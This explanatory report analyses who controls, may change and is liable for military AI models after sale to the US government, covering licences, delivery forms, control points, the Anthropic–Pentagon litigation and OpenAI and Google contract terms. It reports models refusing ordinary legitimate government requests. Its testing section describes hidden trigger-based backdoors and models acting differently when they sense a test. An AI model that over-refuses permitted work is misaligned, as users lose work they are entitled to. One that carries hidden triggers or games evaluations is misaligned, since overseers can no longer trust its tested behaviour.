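# Military AI after its sale to a government: who controls it, who may change it and who is liable

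## What does a government buy, and what does it mean to control it?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sift intelligence, plan operations, move supplies or help direct weapons. Much of it now begins as a general-purpose model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text and other data and which can summarise a report, write code or draft a schedule on request. Such a model is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and it is easy to switch from one military task to another. A government may retrain the model it bought, rename it and use it for work the company never planned for. If the system then fails, or the company objects, several organisations may claim a say over it, and each may have reasons to deny responsibility for the result.

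The US armed forces already use such models on a large scale. In May 2026 the War Department (also known as the Department of Defense) published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release naming eight companies that are to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department also counted more than 1.3 million users of its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months. An "agreement" can mean several things, however. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The companies also do different work. OpenAI trains models, for instance, while Oracle mainly sells database software and computing capacity.

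### What changes hands

A government that buys AI usually gets a licence (permission to use software on stated terms) or a service that somebody else runs, rather than ownership. The Pentagon's procurement rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), makes the licence the normal route for commercial software. Its *227.7202-1 Policy* directs officials to accept the licences that companies customarily offer the public, unless those licences conflict with federal procurement law or fail to meet the user's needs. Under *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, the government has only the rights that the licence specifies. An agency that wants more, such as a right to modify the program, must negotiate for it, and the contract must list the rights it obtained.

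When a buyer licenses an AI model, it mostly licenses the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further. Training a delivered model further on new data, called retraining or fine-tuning, changes how the model behaves. It also complicates ownership, because the retrained model contains both the company's work and the customer's.

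The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the US government, has tried to separate ownership of a model from ownership of the changes made to it for the government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause that it later replaced, left the base model with the company but counted a version fine-tuned for the government as a "Custom Development" that the government would own. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and keeps the general division. The government owns custom developments created specifically for it, and contractors keep the underlying models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause covers GSA's procurements and is not a Pentagon-wide rule. Even where it applies, the government could own its alterations and still need a licence for the underlying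 model.

A company can limit the use of its model in two ways. A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model. A trained restriction is a refusal or limit that the company has trained into the model, and it applies regardless of the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the department, describes both. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has separate safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. But the court called the usage policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

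In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the version made for national security work, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The order does not specify whether training or the separate safeguards caused the refusals. In either case, a built-in limit blocked the requests, whereas a usage policy alone would have let them through and left the company to complain later.

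### Four forms of delivery

In the simplest arrangement, the model runs on computers that the vendor (the company that developed it) operates or rents, and the customer's software sends it prompts and receives answers over a network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a version of this for classified work. The company says that its deployment is cloud-only, that it runs and updates its own safety filters, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. It also says that it will not place models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. The contract passages quoted in the statement set out permitted uses and do not mention OpenAI's control of the filters, so an outsider cannot tell from them how firmly the contract protects that control.

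A government can instead have the model hosted in a cloud that it has authorised for its own data. The US military grades such clouds by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified and controlled unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret data. Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists access through Amazon's and Google's clouds with authorisations up to level 6, and separate "Claude Gov" models for classified environments on Amazon's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company built those models using feedback from government customers, and only people who work in classified environments can use them. When Claude became available to government users of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Anthropic noted that customers could add their own safeguards with Bedrock's tools. A refusal can therefore come from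 the customer's safeguards as well as the vendor's.

Some customers want the weights themselves, on an isolated network (one with no outside connection). The model arrives as files and runs on machines that the government or its contractors operate. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, suit this arrangement. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May release, is a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also release the architecture, code and training data. A government with only the weights can run and retrain the model without knowing what its developer trained it on.

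In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) treats possession of a model's weights as decisive. He argues that a government that holds them "commands the capability on its own terms", because no vendor can withdraw the model by changing its policy. His preprint is an argument about industry structure and does not test a deployment. It is persuasive on the narrow point of withdrawal, since a company cannot disable a model on a network it cannot reach. But possession does not determine whether the licence permits a new use or whether the model would perform well in it.

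In the fourth form, a contractor called an integrator builds the vendor's model into a larger military system and sells the whole system. The soldier who uses it may have no dealings with the vendor. Anthropic, Amazon and the data company Palantir announced such an arrangement in November 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would reach defence customers through a Palantir system rated at Impact Level 6 and hosted on Amazon's cloud. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), customers worked in Palantir's AI platform and reached Claude through SageMaker, an Amazon-managed service, within Palantir's secure infrastructure. Axios also mentioned Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that the contractor Scale AI was offering to the Pentagon, so a renamed military version of another company's model is not unusual.

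One delivery can combine a government cloud with an integrator's product, as in the Palantir arrangement. People cannot tell from a delivery's label alone who can access the running model. Claude Gov, for example, ran in a commercial company's cloud, but Anthropic had no access to it after the department deployed it.

### The parties

The vendor, the cloud host and the integrator each do part of the work. A June 2026 draft of the GSA clause, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), defined the roles. The developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model. The system operator hosts and runs it. The integrator selects, configures and adapts it for a particular use, with standing instructions, reference documents and guardrails. Another category covered whoever delivers the finished product to government users. GSA later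 restructured these provisions, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) records, and the duties that the final clause passes down apply to subcontractors that handle government data. The June definitions are still useful for showing who does what, though one company can fill several of the roles.

Duties can also fall on a party that cannot carry them out alone. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor integrating another company's model may have to meet the clause's requirements without controlling that model. The contractor then depends on the vendor to report system changes and security incidents.

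The government's procurement office negotiates the licence and manages the contract, including after the purchase. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests US acquisition policy against a worked scenario. It finds that M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum, supports contract terms on continued testing, independent evaluation and rollback to an earlier version, as well as performance standards that a new version must meet before anyone deploys it. It also finds that the policies notably lack a standard technical control for detecting drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions of use move away from those of training. Drift can occur even if a model's weights never change.

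The commander is the officer responsible for the operation in which the system is used. Commanders seldom negotiate the licence, and the procurement officials who do are seldom present during operations, so the person who relies on the model's output during an attack may never have read the licence's limits on its use.

### Four meanings of control

People who argue about control of military AI often mean different things by "control". One meaning is legal authority over the use of force, which a state exercises through its government and chain of command. Buying software does not give the seller any of that authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted this publicly in February 2026 when he wrote that the US defense department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

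Contractual rights are what each party may demand, refuse or end under the agreement. For instance, FedScoop reports that the final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. Such a right needs one person to invoke it and another to comply, and the program keeps running until somebody with access halts it. That access is technical control, the ability to replace, retrain, disconnect or switch off the model. The GSA clause covers the means of control separately from the right to suspend use. It also requires the model to come with "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention, as quoted by MeriTalk.

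The remaining meaning of control is knowing what the system is doing: which version is running, what people ask it, what it answers and what happens next. The other powers are much less useful without this knowledge. A company cannot enforce a ban on a use it never hears about, and a commander who can switch the system off needs to know when there is a reason to do so.

Claude Gov shows how these powers can be split between a vendor and a government. Anthropic had a contractual right to limit the model's use, through a usage policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had almost no other power. On the evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. The department had legal authority over military operations, and it tested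 each new model, as the cloud providers also did, before approving it for use. But it had agreed, through its suppliers, to limits that it later considered intolerable. It also had to treat the model as a "black box", meaning that people could examine its outputs but not trace how it produced them. The court accepted Anthropic's evidence on access because the government did not rebut it. Evidence of what Anthropic could not do does not establish that the department could retrain the model by itself.

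OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement, if it works as the company describes, divides the powers differently. Because OpenAI would run the filters, it could change what the system will answer and learn something about how the customer uses it, without having any authority over military operations.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, fear this kind of influence. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what the logs record, and who gives final approval. A human can approve every action, they argue, and the state can still lack sovereignty if a supplier has determined which options that human sees. They list five routes by which a supplier acquires such influence without any command authority:

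- restrictions written into the model or its terms of service
- updates that alter its behaviour
- the threat of withdrawal
- records that only the supplier can read
- the gradual adjustment of military habits to whatever the product happens to do well

The paper is conceptual and does not measure these effects. Its argument also applies more strongly to some forms of delivery than to others. A vendor can use updates and withdrawal as leverage when it runs the model as a service. It has much less leverage over weights on an isolated network, where it can at most decline to supply the next model. Restrictions trained into the model are also present there, because they are part of the weights.

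### An invented case

The following case is hypothetical, and the company, the country and both product names are made up.

A vendor adapts its general-purpose model to forecast military demand for fuel and spare parts and propose delivery schedules. A defence ministry's procurement office licenses the model under the name Waybill for logistics planning, the only military use for which the vendor has tested it. An integrator installs the weights on an isolated network. The vendor receives no data from that network and cannot reach the model.

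Later, the ministry's engineers retrain Waybill on radar records and past alerts. They rename it Lookout and connect it to the air-defence warning system, where it ranks incoming reports by apparent threat and drafts warnings for the duty commander. Lookout cannot fire a weapon, but it influences what the commander looks at first and how urgent each report seems.

Then a crisis begins with a neighbouring state. The vendor learns of the new use from the integrator and tells the ministry that the model is unfit for it. The commander, whose staff now rely on Lookout, has to decide whether to keep it running.

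In this case the state and its commander have legal authority over the system. They also have the technical ability to stop or change it, provided that the ministry's engineers can disconnect it without disabling the warnings themselves. The vendor has whatever rights the licence gives it. Knowledge is the hardest to assign, because each side has only part of it. The vendor's engineers know how they trained Waybill and where it tended to fail, but they have never seen Lookout. The ministry's engineers know what they added and can watch the system work, but they may not know what the original training left in it. The vendor's warning could therefore be right about the model it delivered but out of date about the one now running, and neither side can check this without the other's help.

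## Who can change or stop the system after delivery?

In the invented Waybill case, the vendor can warn the ministry about Lookout but cannot switch it off, because the model runs on a network that the vendor cannot reach. If the ministry had bought the same model as a vendor-run service, the vendor could have switched it off. The licence might be the same in both cases, but different people would have practical control of the running system.

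### Seven points of control

- Access credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let people and programs use the model. Whoever issues them can cancel them, for one user or for everybody.
- Hosting means running the computers on which the model works. The host can switch them off.
- The weights are the model itself, so anyone with a usable copy can run or retrain it elsewhere.
- System instructions are standing text that the model receives before each request, such as an order to answer only from approved documents. A change to this text alters the model's behaviour at once, without any retraining.
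- Monitoring covers the records of requests and answers and any software that scans them. Some monitoring software only keeps records, while some can also block a request.
- Updates replace the model or the software around it.
- Maintenance staff have administrator accounts and know how to repair, restart or reconfigure the system.

When the vendor runs the service, it holds most of these controls. It issues the keys that connect the customer's software to the model, although the customer usually decides which of its own staff may log in. The vendor keeps the model's weights and runs the computers, or rents them from a cloud host that could also switch them off. Both vendor and customer can write system instructions. The vendor can usually see at least some of the traffic, and it can install a new version without the customer doing anything. Its own engineers maintain the system. OpenAI says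 its cloud-only arrangement works this way.

In a government-authorised cloud, the agency manages its users' accounts, writes the system instructions and can add its own safeguards. The cloud host runs the machines, keeps the working copy of the weights and maintains the service. The logs normally stay in the agency's part of the cloud, where the vendor may be unable to read them. The vendor still makes each new version, but the host has to load it. A vendor that wants to stop the model therefore needs help from the host, which has its own obligations to the government.

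On an isolated network, the government or its contractor controls everything except the development of the vendor's next version. It issues the accounts, runs the machines, stores the weights, writes the instructions, keeps the logs and decides what to install. Staffing may be the weak point, because if only a few of a contractor's engineers know how to rebuild the system after a fault, the government depends on them, whatever its contract says about ownership.

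With an integrator's product, users log in to the integrator's platform, and the integrator writes the instructions that define the model's task. A cloud host, the integrator or the government may hold the weights and logs. The integrator also fits each new model into the product and could switch to another company's model without changing the interface. Its engineers are likely to be the first people the customer calls. The integrator can change the system's behaviour without altering the weights, and the soldier and the vendor might both fail to notice.

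The table shows who is likely to hold each control, based on where the model runs and who maintains it. A contract can assign these controls differently.

| Control point | Vendor-run service | Government cloud | Isolated network | Integrator's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access credentials | Vendor admits the customer; customer admits its users | Government | Government or its contractor | Integrator and government |
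| Hosting | Vendor, or the cloud host it rents from | Cloud host | Government or its contractor | Cloud host, integrator or government |
| Weights in use | Vendor | Cloud host | Government or its contractor | Whoever hosts the model |
| System instructions | Vendor and customer | Government | Government or its contractor | Mainly integrator |
| Monitoring | Vendor, plus the customer's own records | Government and cloud host | Government or its contractor | Integrator and government |
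| Updates | Vendor makes and installs them | Vendor makes them; host loads them | Vendor makes them; government installs them | Vendor makes them; integrator fits them in |
| Maintenance staff | Vendor's | Cloud host's | Government's or contractor's | Integrator's |

A commander needs to know who has stop authority, meaning both the right to halt a running system and the means to do it. A commander may have the right to halt an integrator's product but be unable to do so without calling the integrator's administrator.

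Halting a model is also much quicker than learning to work without it. After the department turned against Anthropic in March 2026, its chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems. In July a government lawyer said the wind-down was still in progress and would finish by 30 September, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a hearing in the California case. A commander could presumably have stopped using Claude on any day in that period, but replacing it in every system that relied on it took months.

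### What the court found about Claude Gov

There is better public evidence about Claude Gov than about the other arrangements. Claude Gov combined two of the forms in the table, a government cloud and an integrator's product. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how it worked, relying mainly on sworn declarations from Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work.

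Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed the model to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic could not access the model or read the department's prompts. The deployed model was also static, so users' documents and questions affected the answers they received but did not change its weights.

Claude Gov included a small monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score and recorded it. Anthropic had no access to the scores. Unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, the tool could not block a request or change an answer, however high the score.

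Anthropic could change the system only by training and supplying a new Claude model, which replaced the old one completely. The department decided whether to install the new model. By contrast, a company can often repair conventional software with a patch that changes a few lines of code. Before installation, the cloud companies and the department tested the new model with prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, though it responded to the department's feedback and requests.

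The government did not rebut any of this, but its silence is stronger evidence on some points than on others. It is quite strong evidence that Anthropic could not reach the systems remotely, because the department and its suppliers ran them, had an obvious interest in showing that Anthropic could reach them, and produced nothing to show it. The account of the testing is also fairly reliable, since the government's lawyers relied on it in their own argument. The evidence that the tests would catch a hidden flaw is weaker, because the California court found only that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's claim that they would. That was enough to decide a lawsuit on the written record, but it does not show how well the tests work.

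The department at first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, gave this warning in a memorandum on 2 March 2026. He wrote it to justify excluding the company as a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its systems on security grounds. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March. In another declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

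The department had also excluded Claude under a second statute, and that exclusion was before the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. At a hearing there in May, the Pentagon still argued that the company might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no way to control its models once they were in classified settings. The law firm Jones Walker quotes an earlier question from the court, which asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The evidence in California answers the part about what happens after delivery, but leaves open much of what happens before.

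### Influence without remote access

Through training, a vendor shapes what a model does well, what it does badly and what it refuses, even if the vendor has no connection to the model once it is deployed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, says that the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to handle more work of this sort. Such refusals can happen without malice or remote access on the vendor's part. A model that has learned to avoid violent material may fail to distinguish an analyst reading an intercepted threat from a person making one.

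When the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in September, it treated this kind of influence as legally important. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the judges counted restrictions trained into Claude as a way of "manipulating" the product. It also argues that a supplier's ordinary ability to push updates, or to cut off a customer who does not pay, could now count against the supplier. If so, a supplier that gives up those controls gains some legal protection, but only against complaints about what it might do after delivery.

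The vendor also chooses what the next version will do. The appeals court noted in an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. A new version may be better at the work the department wants but more likely to refuse some of it, and the department cannot separate the two in the model's weights. It can reject the new version, as the California court pointed out, because it controls when a model goes into use. But it would then be left with the old one, whose performance may drift as an enemy changes its equipment and tactics.

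Finally, a vendor can refuse to supply the next version or to help with the current one. Neither refusal stops a model that is already running. The government may feel the loss of help sooner than the lack of a new version, because a fault can appear at any time and the vendor's engineers know things about the training that nobody else does. Anthropic, for example, helped the disease-control agency with its refused prompts. The same expertise can also make it easier to switch vendors. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

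### What tests can miss

Testing before deployment is the government's main protection against unwelcome behaviour in a new version. It works well for behaviour that is common or that testers expect. For example, if a vendor has said publicly that its model should not help with a certain task, testers can request that task in many different ways and check how the model responds.

Rare behaviour is harder to find. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 requests of a certain type, and that testers try 1,000 such requests. They have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1000) of never seeing the fault. They would need roughly 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the armed forces then sent the model 100,000 such requests a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because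 a test is always a small sample of later use.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. Somebody could train a model to answer normally unless a prompt contained a particular phrase, date or place name. Testers who did not know the trigger would find it only by luck, and running more ordinary prompts would hardly improve their chances. A model might also behave differently if it detects signs that a request is artificial, which would make good test results weaker evidence of how it would behave in an operation.

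Test results also apply only to the use and configuration that were tested. The testers who approved Waybill for planning fuel deliveries learned nothing about how it would rank radar reports. Even if the use stayed the same, an integrator might rewrite the system instructions or connect the model to a new data source the week after the tests ended. The system would then differ from the one the testers approved, even though the model's weights had not changed.

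### The case for worrying about a black box

Once remote access was no longer at issue, the government's lawyers based their case on these limits. According to Parloff, James Harlow, who argued for the government in July, compared a model with a rifle. An army can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specification, but nobody can check a large model this way, because people cannot read its weights as they would read a design or a program. Only the vendor knows how it trained the model. The department wants the latest models, so it faces this uncertainty with each delivery, which might contain a new restriction that the vendor has not disclosed.

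This argument applies even if the vendor intends no sabotage but sincerely believes some lawful military uses are wrong or unsafe and trains its next model accordingly. Harlow said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that such a "corporate moral judgment" might be built into a later version. The department might then discover the restriction only when a commander made an unusual request in an emergency. There is not yet a reliable way to inspect a model, so the buyer has to trust what the vendor says about it, and the government contended that it had lost that trust.

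Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were so different, since a supplier could hide self-destruct software in any new shipment. Harlow answered that a model is more opaque than both ordinary software and hardware. He had a point, because engineers can at least read a drone's code if they can obtain it, though they may still miss a great deal in a large program.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every company at the forefront of AI sells an opaque product and has privileged knowledge of it. He added that a real saboteur would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by arguing over contract terms, and would instead agree to everything and then do its damage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology already in its systems, but did not claim that the audit had found anything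 wrong. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that another of the company's lawyers told the appeals court that a government can simply not buy a model it finds unsuitable.

The government's argument is a persuasive reason to test every new model, keep an alternative ready and avoid relying on a single vendor for urgent work, but a much weaker reason to distrust one vendor in particular. Anthropic's two limits were public, so testers knew what to look for. A vendor that accepted every contract term might still have trained unwanted refusals into its model, perhaps by accident, and the department would have had less warning of them. The argument still has some force against a vendor with declared limits, because training a model to refuse one task can make it refuse similar tasks that the vendor never meant to restrict. For example, an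 analyst who asks how to defend a town against autonomous drones might get a refusal that the vendor intended for people who build them. The two courts disagreed about how far such worries could justify an exclusion, partly because they applied different statutes.

### The F-35 comparison

Air forces have had a similar argument about the F-35, an American fighter that many US allies fly. Some people in the buying countries feared that Washington had a "kill switch", a hidden way to disable the aircraft remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied this in 2025, but a denial from the seller's side cannot fully reassure a buyer that cannot inspect all the software. Even if the denial is true, a buyer could still be in serious difficulty.

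The F-35 depends on a continuing supply of spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help its sensors to recognise an enemy's radars and missiles. If the United States stopped supplying them, the aircraft could still fly at first. Over the following months, more of them would be grounded for lack of parts, and the rest would be less able to recognise new threats. An air force with large stocks of parts, or its own means of preparing mission data, could keep operating the aircraft effectively for longer.

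Like an F-35 cut off from supplies, a model on an isolated network keeps working, but its information about the enemy becomes outdated. The model is easier to maintain in some ways, because its weights do not wear out and a government that holds them can copy them for almost nothing. The government can also retrain the model on its own data if it has the engineers and computers. If it uses the model through a vendor's service, however, it has less control than it would over the fighter, because the vendor can turn off the service without needing a hidden switch.

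The comparison is less helpful for the government's worry about hidden restrictions. An air force that runs short of engines or current radar data can usually see the shortage coming and plan around it. But the department might use a model for a year before anyone makes a request that reveals a refusal trained into it.

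## What does the contract let each side do?

Unlike a restriction trained into the model, a usage policy depends on the customer agreeing to it. Armed forces often agree indirectly, through an integrator or a cloud company that has its own agreement with the vendor.

### How a vendor's terms reach a soldier

A contract binds the organisations that sign it. When an integrator builds a vendor's model into a military product, the vendor's usage policy is at first only a promise between those two companies. The government has to follow the policy only if the integrator repeats it in its own contract with the agency. The agency then has to turn the policy into orders or training for the people who use the system. At each step, somebody can leave the policy out or weaken it.

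The government's terms pass in the other direction, because the prime contractor has to put certain government clauses into its agreements with subcontractors. Procurement lawyers call this "flow-down". GSA's March 2026 draft clause went further and made the prime contractor responsible for any company whose model it used, even one that was not a subcontractor. Legal 500 advises integrators to rewrite their supplier agreements to require vendors to supply the information that the integrators must give the government.

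The integrator is party to both contracts, and their terms may conflict. Suppose that Waybill's integrator licensed the model for logistics planning only, but sold the ministry a product for any lawful use. The ministry's contract does not forbid its engineers from connecting Lookout to the air-defence system, but the integrator had no right to promise that use. The vendor can complain to the integrator, which may have no power to make the ministry stop.

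Another document can also override a usage policy that has passed every step. Agencies that buy through GSA's schedules (catalogues of ready-made contracts) usually accept the vendor's standard commercial licence, according to the law-firm note *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA's March draft did not mention those licences, and GSA's terms would have prevailed wherever the two conflicted. Mondaq reports that the final clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements. A usage policy would presumably still apply to subjects the clause does not cover.

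### Enforcing a term without seeing the use

A vendor that discovers a breach can demand that the customer stop, claim damages or end the agreement, but it needs evidence to do any of these. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, so it would have had to learn of a forbidden use from an integrator, a journalist or an official. An official who disclosed classified details might be committing a crime. If the vendor went to court, the government would hold the records and could resist releasing them.

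Damages are a poor remedy for a vendor because they compensate for financial loss, and the vendor may have been paid in full even if its model helped to choose a target in breach of its policy. Ending the agreement is a stronger threat, and OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. But ordinary US procurement contracts generally require a supplier to keep working while it disputes a breach with the government. Ending a licence also does not remove the model's weights from an isolated network.

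OpenAI addresses the problem of evidence by running the service itself. It says its classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by type, will let it check independently that the department respects its limits. This is an advantage over Anthropic's position, but a classifier can examine only what passes through the service. A request to rank a list of vehicles by threat might look the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a weapon acts on it.

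### Any lawful use

An any-lawful-use clause settles many of these disputes in advance by letting the government use the model for any purpose the law permits. The Department of War (2026) made this its standard in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum issued on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, which ended on 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services.

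Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and the same memorandum made this a primary criterion for future purchases. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" received authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

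The clause only gives permission. It does not make a model competent at a new task or remove a refusal that the vendor has trained into the weights. GSA tried to deal with refusals in its March draft, which said that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce an answer because of the company's discretionary policies. But the same sub-paragraph added that this did not require the company to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its policy but could have left the same refusal in the model, even though the user would see no difference between the two.

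If the ministry had bought Waybill under such a clause, the vendor could still warn that the model was unfit for air defence, but the ministry could ignore the warning without breaking the contract.

### What the suppliers accepted

DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that all eight companies in the May announcement had signed agreements to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department did not publish the contracts. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had not shown them to Congress either. She requested the full text of all eight and asked whether their terms were identical and whether OpenAI's had changed between February and May.

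An outsider can therefore compare only two suppliers in any detail, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI chose which passages of its contract to publish, and those terms may since have changed. The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms. Its report relies on an anonymous source and the full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

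OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits. The company says one of its "red lines" is no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The contract bars the model from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy required human control, this clause would forbid nothing. Warren points out that no US law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

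The department can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says this would not matter, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this for the directive, which it cites by date, 25 January 2023. The support is weaker for the surveillance passages, which name statutes without fixing a version, and for the general permission, which refers only to "applicable law". A court might take that phrase to mean the law at the time of use.

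OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require a model on the weapon. This is persuasive for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a distant data centre could still pick a target and send it to the weapon.

OpenAI strengthened the limits on surveillance two days after announcing the contract. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition of 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired personal data. Warren objects to an all-lawful-use standard partly because the department buys such data in bulk. The new wording meets some of her concern, but it covers "deliberate" tracking and does not mention information the department collects about Americans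 incidentally. She asked whether the contracts allow such collection. OpenAI also says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement, but this promise does not appear in the contract wording it quoted.

Google's limits are weaker. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a passage in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", which lawyers normally use for a prohibition. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the words about human oversight may cover only weapons or surveillance as well. If they cover both, mass surveillance with a human in charge would be acceptable.

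Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised Google's contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A court might give that language some weight when interpreting the rest of the agreement, but it would be a weak basis for stopping a use that the department considered lawful.

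| Term | OpenAI, in the passages it published | Google, as reported | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | "Lawful operational use" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
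| Who decides what is lawful | Nobody named | Nobody named in the reports | Not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Vendor's staff | Engineers and researchers with security clearances | Not reported | Not public |
| Veto over operations | None quoted; OpenAI says it could terminate for breach | None over lawful decisions | Not public |

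Who decides what is lawful may matter more than the differences in wording. During an operation, the department's lawyers advise the commander. The reported terms deny Google a veto only over lawful decisions, so in principle it could object to an unlawful one, but they give it no way to establish that a decision was unlawful. A lawsuit might settle the question months later, if Google ever learned of the use. During the operation, "any lawful use" in practice means any use the department believes is lawful.

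A company can refuse work before it signs a contract. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. More than 560 Google employees published a letter urging its chief executive to refuse all classified military work, hours before news of the company's classified deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Once Google has supplied a general-purpose model for any lawful use, however, it cannot refuse an individual project such as the drone swarms.

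### Who should set the limits?

One argument for any-lawful-use clauses is that democratic institutions should decide how the armed forces use AI. Voters choose the government, legislators pass laws and control military spending, and courts can review what officials do, whereas a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If a company's usage policy forbids something the law allows, private individuals have in effect made a rule for the armed forces, and they can change it without asking anyone. Another argument is that separate policies are hard to follow in practice. A department that buys from eight companies could face eight sets of limits, and a commander combining several models in one operation would struggle to keep track of them.

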